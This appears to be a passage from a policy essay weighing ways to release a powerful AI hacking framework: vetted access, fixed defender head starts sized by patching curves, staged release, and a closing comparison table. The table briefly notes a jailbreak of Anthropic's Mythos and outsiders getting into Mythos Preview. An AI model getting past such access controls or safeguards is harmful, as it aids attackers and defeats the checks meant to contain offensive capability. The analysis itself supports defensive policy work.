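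Outsiders also find it harder to check the publisher's claims. When rumours of an encryption breakthrough spread in November, even Schneier, a leading expert, had no inside knowledge (*Will AI Break Cryptography This Week?*, 2026). He mentioned that a new body, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, will review such results when AI systems discover them. Independent reviewers can check a finding without making it public, provided that they see the details and the company doesn't choose them.

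General claims about a model are easier to check than individual findings. Epoch AI combined about fifteen public tests of hacking ability and estimated that Mythos Preview was around seven months ahead of the trend. This supports Anthropic's claim of a large advance, but a maintainer can't use it to check whether a particular flaw is real.

Restricted release also gives power to the company that controls access. Anthropic sells a security product that runs on Mythos 5.2, and it also decides which security companies, including possible competitors, may use the same model. By default, it keeps customers' Mythos data for 30 days to watch for misuse. The government in turn has power over Anthropic. VandeHei reported that the administration had secretly rejected or pulled back several models, and companies that lose a model this way may never learn why.

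AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (August 2025) argues that such restrictions make everyone depend on a few firms whose systems they can't inspect or adapt. It supports restricting technology designed for unlawful use, but general-purpose technology only when there is confident evidence of serious harm. Its judgment that the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages is out of date after the attacks of 2026, but its concern about dependence looks stronger after the 19-day suspension.

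These drawbacks are smaller for an ordinary agent framework, because a user the publisher turns away can download a different one. For the same reason, turning away an attacker achieves less.

Vetted access could also reduce capability spillover. Soares's proposal to share dangerous insights only within a closed network would keep most of the benefit to safety research and less of the benefit to developers, so in the earlier notation c would fall by more than s. But many safety researchers work at AI companies, and others may join one later.

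### Giving defenders a head start

A fixed period of early access for defenders would avoid some of these drawbacks, because everyone else gets the tool on a known date. Defenders could use an open-weight model on the developer's servers for a set time before anyone can download it. A fixed length matters because officials and businesses that benefit from the restriction would otherwise have reasons to keep extending it.

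An August 2026 open letter, reported in Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026), called the present a "defenders' window" in which AI could help repair weaknesses that had built up for years. The signatories expected attacks to become more numerous and complicated in the months ahead.

The patching curve fitted earlier to Qualys' data gives a rough idea of how long the period should last. About 33% of machines are still vulnerable 30 days after a patch comes out, 15% after 60 days and 11% after 90. If the patches are ready on the first day, extending the period beyond 90 days therefore gains very little.

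Some machines will still be vulnerable when attackers get the tool, because owners can't install patches until defenders have found the flaws and maintainers have fixed them. If finding and fixing the flaws takes 60 days of a 90-day delay, owners have 30 days to install the patches, and a third of machines are still vulnerable when the delay ends. Sixty days is optimistic, given how slowly maintainers have patched the flaws reported under Project Glasswing. A longer delay would help, as would early access for people who can write and install fixes.

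Restricting access stops being useful soon after attackers get something equivalent. UK AISI found that on one set of hacking tasks, two open-weight models matched the best closed models released four to five months earlier. In 2025, the gap was six to ten months. It cautioned that this doesn't predict whether open models will soon repeat the jump that Mythos Preview made. Lawfare agreed with the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of English-speaking countries, that it is no longer possible to limit AI's offensive abilities to well-meaning users. That may be true in the long run, but a few months would be enough for much of the patching.

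A small group could also give defenders a head start. Our research group could send its framework to maintainers of widely used software and a few security companies, and announce that everyone will get it in 90 days. It would not need lawyers or police to deal with a leak, because a leak would only bring the planned release forward. But the head start would do little about fraud, which no patch prevents, or about spillover, since AI developers would get the same code three months later.

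| Option | Whom it reaches | Whom it stops | Can the publisher undo it? | How it has held up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vetted sale of copies | Approved buyers who can pay | Criminals without a cracked copy | Hardly, once a copy leaks | Cobalt Strike leaked widely; unauthorized use fell 80% after a costly campaign |
| Vetted access on the publisher's servers | Approved users; others may get a filtered version | Most outsiders, until one gets past the checks | Yes, for future use | Anthropic fixed a jailbreak quickly, but outsiders got into Mythos Preview |
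| Delay or defender head start | Chosen defenders first, then everyone | Attackers, until the date or a substitute arrives | Yes, until the public release | Project Glasswing found flaws much faster than maintainers fixed them |
| Staged release | A growing group, or everyone with a weaker version first | People who need the later stages | Only the stages still to come | Others published a model of GPT-2's full size after six months |
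| Results without code | Readers who can write the code | Less skilled attackers, and people checking the work | The code can follow; the idea can't be taken back | Broadley soon built an agent similar to ARC Evals' |
| Leaving out a component | Everyone, with a less complete tool | People who can't replace the missing part | The part can follow; the rest can't be recalled | SATAN contained no attacks, but attackers had other programs for them |
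| Detections with the tool | Everyone, plus users of updated security software | Attackers who don't change the tool | No, but there is little reason to | Google could target old cracked copies of Cobalt Strike |
| Licence terms | Everyone | Organizations that fear a lawsuit | Not usually for copies already released | Reported military use of Meta's models despite a ban |
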